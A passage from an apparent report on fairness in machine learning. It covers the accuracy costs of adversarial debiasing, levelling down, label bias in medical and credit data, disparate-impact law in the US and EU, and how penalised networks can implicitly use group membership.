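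The small loss of AUC is unsurprising, because equalized odds doesn't require the model to ignore real differences in infection rates, and those rates can't have differed much between most ethnic groups when only 4% to 12% of the patients at each site were infected. It is consistent with the heavy losses on the Dutch data, where the aim was full removal and the gap in base rates was 42 points.

A later study shows that an almost unchanged AUC can hide a drawback of debiasing. In *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) replaced the adversary with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones. They gave larger rewards for correct answers about patients from rarer ethnic groups. The three figures in each cell are for an ordinary network, an adversarially trained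 one and the reinforcement-learning model.

| | Infected patients detected | Uninfected patients flagged | Spread of true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 89.0%, 87.9%, 87.6% | 36.9%, 40.5%, 48.8% | 6.6, 5.0, 4.7 |
| Birmingham | 87.3%, 86.7%, 87.9% | 33.3%, 36.3%, 42.6% | 6.9, 7.2, 5.7 |
| Bedfordshire | 87.0%, 87.7%, 93.5% | 19.7%, 22.1%, 30.9% | 5.9, <0.1, 3.0 |

The adversary increased false alarms at all three sites, by 24 to 36 per 1,000 uninfected patients, without clearly detecting more infections. Reinforcement learning increased them by 93 to 119 per 1,000. Its detection rates were more equal than the ordinary network's at every site, but the burden fell largely on uninfected patients, who face further tests and a stay in the area for suspected cases after a false alarm. The adversary's nearly perfect equality in Bedfordshire is probably a coincidence, given how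 few infected patients from ethnic minorities there were.

Adversarial debiasing doesn't always reduce performance. On another task, predicting the discharge status of intensive-care patients, the adversarial network had a higher AUC than the ordinary one (0.861 against 0.847) and raised fewer false alarms. Its false positive rates were also more equal across ethnic groups, but its true positive rates were slightly less equal.

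### When an adversary costs little because it changes little

Parikh and colleagues also tried adversaries on the chest X-rays, both unconditional ones and ones conditioned on the diagnosis. The AUC for each disease stayed at about 0.84, but probes could still recover the patient's sex with an AUC of about 0.95. The equalized-odds gaps were 10 and 9 points for the ordinary models in the main experiments, 3 and 4 with the unconditional adversary, and 7 and 8 with the conditional one, even though the conditional adversary is the one that aims at equalized odds. Neither adversary came close to removing the information about sex, so the theory about what complete removal guarantees barely applies to these models.

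An adversary can also fail to help because the disparity has another cause. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. It measured bias as the area between two groups' ROC curves, which plot a model's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. The area is zero if the model distinguishes right from wrong answers equally well in both groups. On mathematics questions, the area between the curves for poorer students and others was 0.018 to 0.023, and the models predicted poorer students' answers less accurately.

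Training against an adversary lowered the AUC on these questions by 0.004 to 0.007 and changed the area by at most 0.0015. The adversary's accuracy was no better than chance, which Dang and colleagues take as a sign that the representation contained little information about the group in the first place. They didn't check this with a fresh probe, so some information may have remained. Hiding the group doesn't make up for having too little data, or unreliable data, about poorer pupils.

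On data from the Open University, with gender as the protected attribute, weaker penalties had no clear effect on any of the four models. At full strength, the penalty lowered one model's AUC from 0.839 to 0.711 and the area from 0.019 to 0.004, but barely changed the other three models. Dang and colleagues call this "a cliff, not a curve", because no setting they tried made a model slightly fairer for a small loss of accuracy.

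*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) reports a modest trade-off between bias and accuracy. Its models identify which of 200 activities, such as frying, a photograph shows. The paper measures bias amplification, which is how much more a model's answers reveal about a person's gender than the true labels do, after enough random errors are added to the labels to match the model's performance. For an ordinary network, an adversary reduced amplification from 8.7% to 7.2% and accuracy from 44.1% to 42.8%.

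The 28% reduction that Tong and colleagues emphasise also includes the effect of a more interpretable model with a filter on its inputs. The adversary alone reduced amplification by 16% to 20% in the three models they tested. Amplification is a less strict measure than demographic parity because it counts only the gender information that the model adds to what is already in the labels.

### Levelling down and how to detect it

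The student model whose predictions collapsed met its fairness target by becoming worse for everyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that a milder form of levelling down is common and rarely justified. Their example is a lung-cancer screening system that misses more future cases among black patients than among white patients. A developer can first lower the threshold for black patients, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by reclassifying some high-risk white patients as low-risk. This helps no black patients and leaves some white patients with undetected cancer.

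The hospital example shows how much a single measure of the gap can leave out. Suppose a predictor identifies 90% of the 300 ill patients in group 1 but only 60% of the 100 in group 2.

| | Found in group 1 | Found in group 2 | Found in total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 270 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 330 | 30 points |
| Lower group 1 | 180 (60%) | 60 (60%) | 240 | 0 |
| Meet in the middle | 225 (75%) | 75 (75%) | 300 | 0 |
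| Raise group 2 | 270 (90%) | 90 (90%) | 360 | 0 |

All three changes achieve equal opportunity, but two of them leave more ill patients undetected than before. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that developers tend to end up with a compromise like the middle one because the fairness criterion requires equal rates without specifying how high they should be. Developers therefore choose the most accurate model that satisfies it. Accuracy falls least when they change the predictions the model is least sure of, and both groups contain such cases. Finding 90% of the ill in group 2 would mean also changing predictions that are more likely to be right.

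They reproduced this pattern with standard examples from Fairlearn and AIF360. Neither example used an adversary, but the explanation applies to any method that developers tune for accuracy at a given level of fairness. They also cite Dominik Zietlow and colleagues' study of image classifiers, in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate of every group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to levelling down, where the better-off group loses and the other group gains nothing. Some losses do help the other group. If the hospital has only 300 courses of treatment, giving one more to group 2 means giving one fewer to group 1. In screening, the gain and the loss are usually separate, because missing a cancer in one patient doesn't help to find one in another.

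To detect levelling down, an auditor needs each group's true and false positive rates before and after debiasing, measured on the same people. A gap narrows by the worse-off group's gain plus the better-off group's loss, so the auditor can calculate how much comes from each. In Zhang and colleagues' census experiment, the gap in true positive rates narrowed almost entirely because the men's rate fell.

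It also matters whether a group's detection rate and false alarm rate fell together. If the model finds fewer ill patients in a group but also raises fewer false alarms there, its threshold may have become stricter, and the hospital can relax it again. If it finds fewer ill patients but raises as many false alarms as before, its predictions for that group have become worse. A fall in the group's AUC would confirm this, and changing the threshold cannot fully repair it.

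The standard deviations in the COVID-19 studies don't show which groups gained or lost. The fall from 3.87 to 2.24 points at Oxford could mean that the model detected more infections in the groups it had served worst, or that it missed more in the groups it had served best.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. A hospital could require the predictor to find at least 85% of the ill patients in each group, which the predictor in the example already does for group 1. The developer would then lower the threshold for group 2 until the predictor found 85 of the 100 ill patients there, and would have no reason to change the threshold for group 1. The lower threshold would cause more false alarms in group 2, and the hospital would have to decide whether its patients are better off with the change.

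## Whether the recorded outcomes can be trusted

A loss of accuracy counts against removal only if the outcomes recorded in the test data are correct and the correlations in those data still hold when an organisation uses the model. Most of the experiments in the previous section tested models on the same kind of records they were trained on. If doctors missed some cases, as in the hospital example, such a test counts the model's correct flags for those cases as mistakes. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that calibration and equal false positive rates also depend on the recorded outcomes being correct. Fairness researchers often acknowledge that the outcomes might be biased, but they rarely measure the bias.

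### Three sources of bias in a dataset

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, studied this problem in medical images. They distinguish the condition a patient actually has, written here as D, from the recorded outcome Y. They also divide the contents of an image into signs of the disease, X_D, and features that reveal the patient's group, X_A. In a photograph of a mole, X_D might be the mole and X_A the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features add nothing to what the signs of disease already reveal about the recorded outcome:

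P(Y | X_D, X_A) = P(Y | X_D).

A dataset can fail this test because groups differ in how a disease looks, P(X_D | D, A), in how common it is, P(D | A), or in how people label it, P(Y | D, A). "Biased" has a wider meaning here than usual, since some of these differences are real and useful. The table gives examples from *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023).

| Source | A difference the model should use | A difference the model should ignore |
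|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Patients in one region have their scans at a later stage because of local referral policy |
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease appears to be in each racial group |
| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis | A language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English |

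An adversary trained to remove age would make a predictor of Alzheimer's disease worse for no good reason. But the data alone can't show whether a difference belongs in the second or third column. *No Fair Lunch* concludes that every method of reducing bias relies on assumptions about causes, whether or not its developers state them.

### Why full removal can't be both effective and harmless

Jones and colleagues call removal effective if an ordinary model's representation would contain information about the group and the debiased representation Z contains none. They call it harmless if Z is as informative about the recorded outcome in the test data as the whole input is:

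I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X).

Removing group features provably can't be both effective and harmless when the training and test data have the same distribution. A well-trained ordinary model uses these features only if they help predict the outcome, so removing them is effective only if they help in the training data. But removing them is harmless only if they don't help in the test data, which can't also be true if the distribution is the same.

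One step in the published proof assumes that a representation independent of the group can't use group features at all, which is not true in general. In Zhang and colleagues' artificial example, the debiased score is independent of the group because it subtracts the group label from a measurement.

The result still holds, by a simpler argument. If Z keeps everything in the input that helps predict Y, then Z is enough to calculate the best possible prediction. Since Z is independent of the group, so is that prediction. An ordinary model that keeps only what it needs for the best prediction would therefore contain no group information to remove.

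Both arguments depend on ideal training with unlimited data. A model trained on few records may pick up accidental correlations with the group, and Jones and colleagues concede that removal might help in that case. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the loss is.

This matters mainly for evaluation. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test data, and under these assumptions such a test can't show that full removal improves accuracy. If removal lowers accuracy, the group information helped to predict the records, but the test doesn't show whether it would help with patients whose records are more accurate or whose circumstances differ.

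### Removal when the test data lack the bias

Jones and colleagues therefore trained models on deliberately biased data and tested them on unaltered data. They paired five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs with sex, age, race or skin type as the protected attribute, which gave eleven combinations. For each, they altered half of the positive cases in one group, such as women or patients aged 60 and over. They blurred the images to change presentation, deleted the cases to change prevalence, or relabelled them as healthy to change annotation. In 660 training runs, they compared ordinary training with training against an unconditional adversary and with a method that conditions on the outcome.

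Without added bias, the unconditional adversary never clearly improved accuracy. With added bias, it helped the affected group only when the images were blurred and the group was easy to recognise. The gains were at most a few percentage points, while some losses elsewhere exceeded ten points. The conditional method showed the same trends.

Classifiers can recognise the group much more easily in some datasets than in others. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports AUCs from 0.64 for sex in one set of retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. The adversary tended to do better where this AUC was higher, with a rank correlation, averaged over the three kinds of bias, of 0.60 for the unaltered group and 0.56 for the affected group (1 would mean identical rankings). Jones and colleagues suggest that where the group is hard to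 recognise, its features are more entangled with signs of disease, so removing them does more damage.

The results contradict the advice in *No Fair Lunch*, which recommended debiased representations for unfair differences in prevalence but said that probably only better data could correct differences in presentation. The artificial blurring may explain why. Only ill patients in the affected group had blurred images, so blur revealed both the group and the diagnosis. The adversary therefore discouraged the model from relying on it. A late referral, in contrast, changes the signs of disease themselves, and hiding the patient's group doesn't teach the model what the early signs look like.

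The experiments also have weaknesses that may have put removal at a disadvantage. Jones and colleagues used one adversary weight for all the datasets, which may have been too high for those with little group information to remove. They also treated the original labels as correct, although software had extracted the labels of both X-ray collections from radiology reports. *No Fair Lunch* warns that this practice can introduce annotation bias.

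Wrong labels do more damage where the group is easy to recognise. A model's prediction combines what is true of each group:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, A = a) P(A = a | X),

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and the records miss a quarter of the ill patients in one of them. A patient in that group has signs that imply a 60% chance of disease. A model that recognises the group learns a risk of 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%. A model that can't recognise it learns the average of 60% and 45%, or 52.5%. If the hospital treats everyone above 50%, only the second model leads to treatment.

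Jones and Glocker confirmed this pattern by mislabelling a quarter of the positive cases in one group and testing on the original labels. Accuracy didn't fall significantly where the AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell more as the AUC rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed. Hiding the group should therefore help against label bias, but the adversary helped little when half of the positive cases had wrong labels.

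### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known case of label bias comes from software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The extra care was for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted medical costs. It did not use race as an input. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the software's predictions with the later health of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital.

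The scores were close to calibrated by race as predictions of cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats black patients. At the score that qualified people automatically, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

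Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that without this difference in health at the threshold, the black share of automatically selected patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% when the model predicted costs, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illnesses. The cost model would have scored better on a test against recorded costs, since its highest-risk patients accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the chronic illness model.

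The case supports the claim that records can be unjust, but demographic parity would have made matters worse. Black patients contributed 11.9% of the observations, so parity would have cut their share of the selected patients from 17.7% to about 12%. The assumption that the groups were equal was false, because black patients had an average of 1.9 chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for white patients, and the cost data hid only part of that difference. Equalized odds with high cost as the outcome would not have solved the problem either, because black patients were sicker than white patients with the same costs.

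### Tests against corrected labels

A few datasets contain both biased and corrected labels, so researchers can train on one set and test on the other. *ABCFair* (2024) did this for several fairness methods on data about school performance. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the corrected ones. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the corrected labels. This is only one dataset, but it shows that an ordinary benchmark can rank methods in the wrong order.

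Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, tested an adversary in this way on models that learned to outline regions in images. They shrank the training outlines for half of the women in a set of face photographs. They substituted outlines from annotators who drew more loosely for half of the darker-skinned patients in a set of skin images. In a set of cell images, one group had an artificial tint and coarser outlines. Each score in the table is the area inside both the model's outline and a reference outline, as a percentage of the area inside at least one of them.

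| | Average overlap, without and with an adversary | Gap between groups, without and with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 93.1%, 92.4% | 5.5, 6.7 |
| Cells | 91.2%, 91.8% | 4.4, 3.7 |
| Skin | 81.7%, 80.3% | 19.6, 13.9 |

The adversary widened the gap on faces and narrowed it on the other two datasets, but it lowered the average overlap on skin images. Parikh, Frank and colleagues propose a method that keeps the group information, learns each group's labelling style and applies the more reliable group's style to everyone. On faces, this method raised the overlap to 96.8% and cut the gap to 0.5 points, but someone has to determine which group's labels are more reliable.

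They also found that biased labels can hide growing unfairness. When the proportion of women with shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured with the biased labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the gap measured with the correct labels rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

### Why equalized odds inherits label bias

Equalized odds compares people with the same recorded outcome, so errors in the record distort the comparison. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 patients in each group of the hospital example are ill, but doctors missed a random 200 of the 300 cases in group 2. In both groups, a predictor flags 80% of the patients who are actually ill and 10% of those who are actually healthy.

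| | Group 1 | Group 2, in fact | Group 2, in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 240 | 240 | 80 |
| Healthy | 700 | 700 | 900 |
| Healthy and flagged | 70 | 70 | 230 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 26% |
| Share flagged | 31% | 31% | 31% |

The predictor satisfies equalized odds on the true outcomes but not on the recorded ones, where 160 correct flags count as false alarms. An adversary that receives the recorded outcomes would push the predictor to satisfy equalized odds on those instead. To do so while still detecting 80% of the ill in both groups, the predictor would have to flag at least 18% of the healthy patients in group 1, even if it flagged no healthy patients in group 2.

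The share of patients flagged doesn't depend on the diagnoses, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity even if the records are wrong. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, proved that a decision rule chosen to satisfy parity on such mislabelled data still satisfies it in reality. The same is true of equal opportunity if the records miss qualified members of the disadvantaged group at a constant rate, because the recorded positives are then a representative sample of the real ones. If doctors mostly miss patients with unusual symptoms, the sample isn't representative, and a rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the records may not satisfy it in reality.

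But under parity the predictor still learns from the faulty records whom to flag.

### What evidence can identify the bias

An analyst can't tell from the hospital's records whether group 2 is healthier or doctors missed two thirds of its cases, and a larger sample of the same records wouldn't help. The analyst needs outside evidence, and the kind needed depends on the suspected bias.

A hospital can detect annotation bias by retesting a random sample of patients or having specialists relabel cases without knowing the patient's group. An analyst can also compare several recorded outcomes, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with costs, chronic illnesses and laboratory results. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a statistical measure to this task, using a sample of 1,024 patients. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*,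 suggest showing health professionals patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. They warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

Measuring differences in prevalence requires a sample that doesn't depend on who visits the clinic, such as a population survey with medical tests. For differences in presentation, the analyst can check whether patients with confirmed disease differ between groups in disease stage or in the scanner used.

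An analyst without reliable labels can look for training labels that disagree with a model's confident predictions. Parikh, Frank and colleagues tested this on the face photographs. When they shrank half of the women's outlines, the rate of suspected errors rose from 3.1% to 15.0% for women and stayed near 3% for men. But the signal weakened when they shrank all of the women's outlines, because the model had learned that the smaller outlines were normal. In the skin images, the rate was 27% for darker skin and 14% for lighter skin before they changed any labels. The difference could reflect worse labels or harder images.

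Some errors leave no evidence in the records. If a lender rejects people who would have repaid, it never observes their repayment, and Liao and Naghizadeh note that its later decisions can't correct the mistake. The lender could detect such mistakes by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally reject. A court has no comparable way to count offences that never led to an arrest.

Even with complete evidence about the causes of a difference, analysts would still have to decide whether a model should use it. *No Fair Lunch* advises them to ask whether the difference will persist where the model is used, whether it has a known biological cause, and whether a medical ethicist would accept the model's use of it.

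## What the law lets a model use, and whether a debiased model complies

In employment, credit, housing and insurance, legislators and courts have partly settled which group differences a model may use. Their rules sometimes allow an input that correlates with race or sex, and sometimes forbid one that predicts the outcome accurately. They also complicate debiasing, because equalising results between groups may require a developer to treat people differently according to their group.

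### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. **Disparate treatment** means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. **Disparate impact** occurs when a rule that doesn't mention the attribute disproportionately disadvantages one group without good reason. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company had required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for many jobs. These requirements excluded far more black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that either measured the ability to do the work.

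Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, stress that showing unequal results is only the first step in a disparate-impact case. The defendant can answer that the practice serves a legitimate purpose (the business-necessity defence). The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose.

This defence can protect a correlation that an adversary trained for demographic parity would remove. Until 2026, the official commentary on the federal credit rules gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. Such a requirement may exclude women and minority applicants at higher rates, but it would probably be lawful if income were demonstrably related to creditworthiness. The result resembles conditional parity with income as the legitimate factor. But a developer can condition on any variable, while a court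 wants evidence that the variable serves the purpose and that no substitute would serve it with less harm.

Improving a model's accuracy doesn't legally justify using most protected attributes directly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) revised the credit rules in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under the commentary to those rules, a statistically sound credit score may include age, provided that it doesn't count old age against the applicant, but it may not include any other protected attribute. A lender that found women more likely to repay than men with the same credit history couldn't use that fact, even if it made every prediction more accurate.

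Computer scientists often use the two legal terms more loosely, calling any use of the protected attribute disparate treatment and any difference in results disparate impact. Xiang and Raji object that disparate treatment depends on intent, which algorithms don't have. A model may therefore be lawful even if it violates demographic parity, and unlawful even if it never receives the protected attribute. For example, a lender that adds neighbourhood to its model to keep out black applicants discriminates intentionally, even though the model doesn't take race as an input.

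### Accurate statistics that insurers may not use

EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. An organisation can therefore justify a neutral rule with unequal effects, but it usually can't justify direct discrimination by sex or race, apart from specific exceptions in the legislation.

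Insurers once had such an exception. A 2004 EU directive prohibited charging men and women different premiums, but let member states exempt insurers if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exemption, and in 2011 the Court of Justice struck it down, effective December 21, 2012. The Court objected that the exemption had no time limit and so conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment. It didn't find the statistics wrong. Women live longer on average and young men have more serious car accidents, but insurers may not use these differences to charge an individual more or less.

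The European Commission then published guidelines that let insurers use factors correlated with sex if these are risk factors in their own right. Car insurers can use engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not a driver's height or weight, presumably because these would mainly be proxies for sex.

Average premiums for men and women can therefore still differ. An adversary that received only the premium would push the insurer's model to cancel the effect of engine size, which the law doesn't require. Conditional removal comes closer to the Commission's distinction, but someone still has to decide that engine size belongs on the list and body weight doesn't.

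Training against an adversary requires data on group membership, and the law restricts those data too. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to process especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once the bias is corrected. Sex and age aren't in this legal category, so developers can use them under ordinary data protection rules.

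American lenders often estimate applicants' race, for instance from surnames and addresses, because Regulation B, which implements the federal law on credit discrimination, limits the information they may obtain. An adversary trained on these estimates removes the predictor's dependence on estimated race, but the predictor may still treat people differently by race where the estimates are wrong.

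### The American retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In December 2025 the Department of Justice removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the change to the credit rules as part of the same government-wide effort.

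The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate. From 1977, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for disparate impact. The CFPB deleted the test on April 22, 2026, and added a statement that the Act doesn't provide for it. Lenders remain liable for intentional discrimination.

The legal dispute is over whether the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act does, relying partly on that law's ban on actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home to someone because of race. The CFPB argues that the credit law has no such wording about effects. Its opponents reply that Congress wanted the law to cover effects. A Senate committee said in a 1976 report that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs*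 as a guide. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

The CFPB also based its proposal on a fear that liability for unequal results encourages lenders to balance those results by race or sex, and so to treat individuals differently. Opponents answered that the agency had given no example of this, and that disparate-impact liability matters most for automated credit models, where intent is hard to prove. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

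The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations challenged the rule in a *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and it took effect on July 21. The last brief is due on January 12, 2027. According to the blog, the losing side is likely to appeal, and the case is likely to reach the Supreme Court eventually.

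Neither the executive order nor the CFPB can repeal other laws. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims in employment and housing, and the housing law also covers mortgages. Several states have their own rules. In July 2025, for example, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, including a claim that its automated lending decisions disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants. One disputed input was the average default rate of students from the applicant's college. That rate may well help to predict default, but using it means judging applicants partly by the records of other people who attended the same college.

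Where only federal law covers the credit, a lender now has less legal reason to debias its model, and debiasing may also have become riskier. The CFPB's new commentary forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies if a lender designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected attribute. Suppose a lender trains against an adversary to approve more women, and the model does this by giving extra weight to inputs that are common among women. Read literally, the commentary could cover that model. But the CFPB doesn't discuss debiasing, and the lender could argue that it was removing an unfair disadvantage. The agency also declined to clarify whether lenders may estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance.

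Special credit programmes are a more open way to pursue equal lending. The law allows them for people who would otherwise be refused credit, but under the same rule for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.

### How a model can reward long hair

Many debiasing methods use the protected attribute during training but don't give it to the finished predictor. Their developers often present this as a way to reduce disparate impact without disparate treatment. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, used an artificial example to show why this approach may not work.

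They simulated 2,000 job applicants. In the simulated past, employers hired on experience alone, and an applicant with about ten years had an even chance. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women five, so employers hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which had no effect on past hiring but was greater on average for women. (The published formulas give the longer hair to the more experienced group, evidently by mistake.)

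Lipton and colleagues then trained a model with a penalty on the correlation between sex and its scores. The model hired men and women at nearly equal rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with at least 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired several less experienced men because theirs was long.

A calculation shows how strong this effect can be. On the simulation's scale, hair length averages 17.5 for women and 7.8 for men. A score that adds experience and hair length has the same average for both sexes only if each unit of hair length counts as much as 0.62 years of experience. The table compares two women under such a score.

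| | Experience | Hair length | Chance of being hired in the past | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 12 years | 5 | 99% | 15.1 |
| Second woman | 8 years | 20 | 0.4% | 20.4 |

The second woman now ranks well above the first, although both belong to the group that the rule should help. The experiment didn't use an adversary, but one that received only the scores would create the same incentive. Training would reward the predictor for raising women's scores relative to men's, and if sex isn't among its inputs, it will use whichever inputs correlate with sex.

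Hair length is not a realistic input for a hiring model, so Lipton and colleagues also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Reviewers had approved men and women at almost the same rate. To simulate discrimination, the researchers relabelled a quarter of the approved women as rejected. They then trained a model to predict the altered decisions, with and without the penalty. The other inputs, such as country and field of interest, predicted sex poorly, with an AUC of only 0.59. The penalty changed 43 test applicants from admission to rejection, including five women whose inputs were more typical of men.

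### Why the most accurate rule has two thresholds

The same paper proves that a rule with a separate threshold for each group is the most accurate way to achieve demographic parity. Let p be the probability that a person's outcome is positive, given everything known about the person, including their group. For yes-or-no decisions, expected accuracy is

1 − P(Y = 1) + 2E[Ŷ(p − ½)].

Only the last term depends on the decisions. Each person selected adds p − ½ to it, so someone with an 80% chance of a positive outcome adds 0.3 and someone with a 40% chance subtracts 0.1. If parity requires the employer to select 30% of each group, the sum is largest when the employer selects the 30% with the highest p in each group. Any other rule that selects the same shares must replace someone with a higher p with someone with a lower one. The best rule therefore uses one threshold for men and another for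 women.

The argument also holds for partial parity, because it works for any pair of shares. A predictor that isn't given the group can match the two-threshold rule's accuracy only by making the same decisions. If the other inputs fully reveal the group, the predictor can do this by reconstructing the group, but then it is effectively applying the two-threshold rule. If they reveal the group only partly, it makes mistakes like those in the hair-length example.

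On the admissions data, the ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The penalty raised this to 77.6%, the most the method could achieve. Separate thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and nearly 100% when accuracy fell by less than one further percentage point. On the Adult data, the penalised model labelled women as high earners at 29% of the men's rate, slightly less than the ordinary model's 31%. Separate thresholds reached 53% at the same accuracy.

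Lipton and colleagues see other advantages in thresholds, which preserve the ranking within each group and let a developer ensure that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place. But the proof defines accuracy as agreement with the recorded outcome, which may be biased, and assumes that the probabilities are known.

In the United States, a 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act prohibits different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to correct an earlier disadvantage. US credit rules also bar race and sex from scoring systems. According to *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022), EU law leaves more room for treating groups differently to correct indirect discrimination. But that room is limited. In 1995 the Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women over equally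 qualified men for public posts in which women were underrepresented.

### Fair networks that recognise the group

If employers may not use separate thresholds for different groups, it matters whether a debiased network applies them implicitly. Lohaus and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities. They used nine yes-or-no labels, such as smiling, young and male, and tested all 72 pairings of one label as the outcome with another as the protected attribute. For each pairing, they trained networks with a penalty on the squared difference between the two groups' average scores, set at 12 different strengths. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe to recover the protected attribute from its last layer.

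In 71 of the 72 combinations, the probe tended to become more accurate as the penalty grew stronger, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict which faces people had labelled attractive, the network's decisions came to depend less on sex, but the probe's accuracy at identifying sex from the network's internal state rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

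The likely reason is the same as in the proof about thresholds. A network that recognises the group can raise one group's scores and lower the other's, which closes the gap at little cost in accuracy. To examine this, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that does so explicitly. It has one output, f, for the outcome and another, g, for the group, and decides by the sign of

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂,

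where the developer chooses a₁ and a₂ to reduce the gap. Both outputs are weighted sums of the same last layer, so the developer can add their weights together. The result has a single output and the same architecture as a network trained with the penalty, and nobody could tell from its structure that it adjusts scores by group.

This explicit version reproduced the penalised networks' decisions about as well as retraining those networks from a new random start did. Lohaus and colleagues could therefore use it to estimate how decisions would change if a person appeared to belong to the other group, by replacing each person's g with the other group's median. For the networks closest to parity, up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% when they only retrained the network. In one task, where the penalty reduced the gap only from 15 points to 10, few decisions changed and they couldn't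 tell whether the network treated people differently by group.

They did not test methods that remove group information from the representation, including adversarial ones, and did not expect the finding to hold for them. If the last layer contains no information about the group, the final step can't adjust scores by group. It remained an open question whether earlier layers encode group membership. Those layers may well have to, because cancelling a difference between groups can require information about who belongs to each group. The negative weight on group membership in Zhang and colleagues' artificial example illustrates this.

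An adversary that receives only the predictor's output is more like the penalty in this experiment, because both act on the scores and leave the representation unconstrained. It is reasonable to expect a similar effect, but this needs its own test. A developer can run one with little compute by training probes on each layer of the predictor before and after debiasing.

### Whether a court would object

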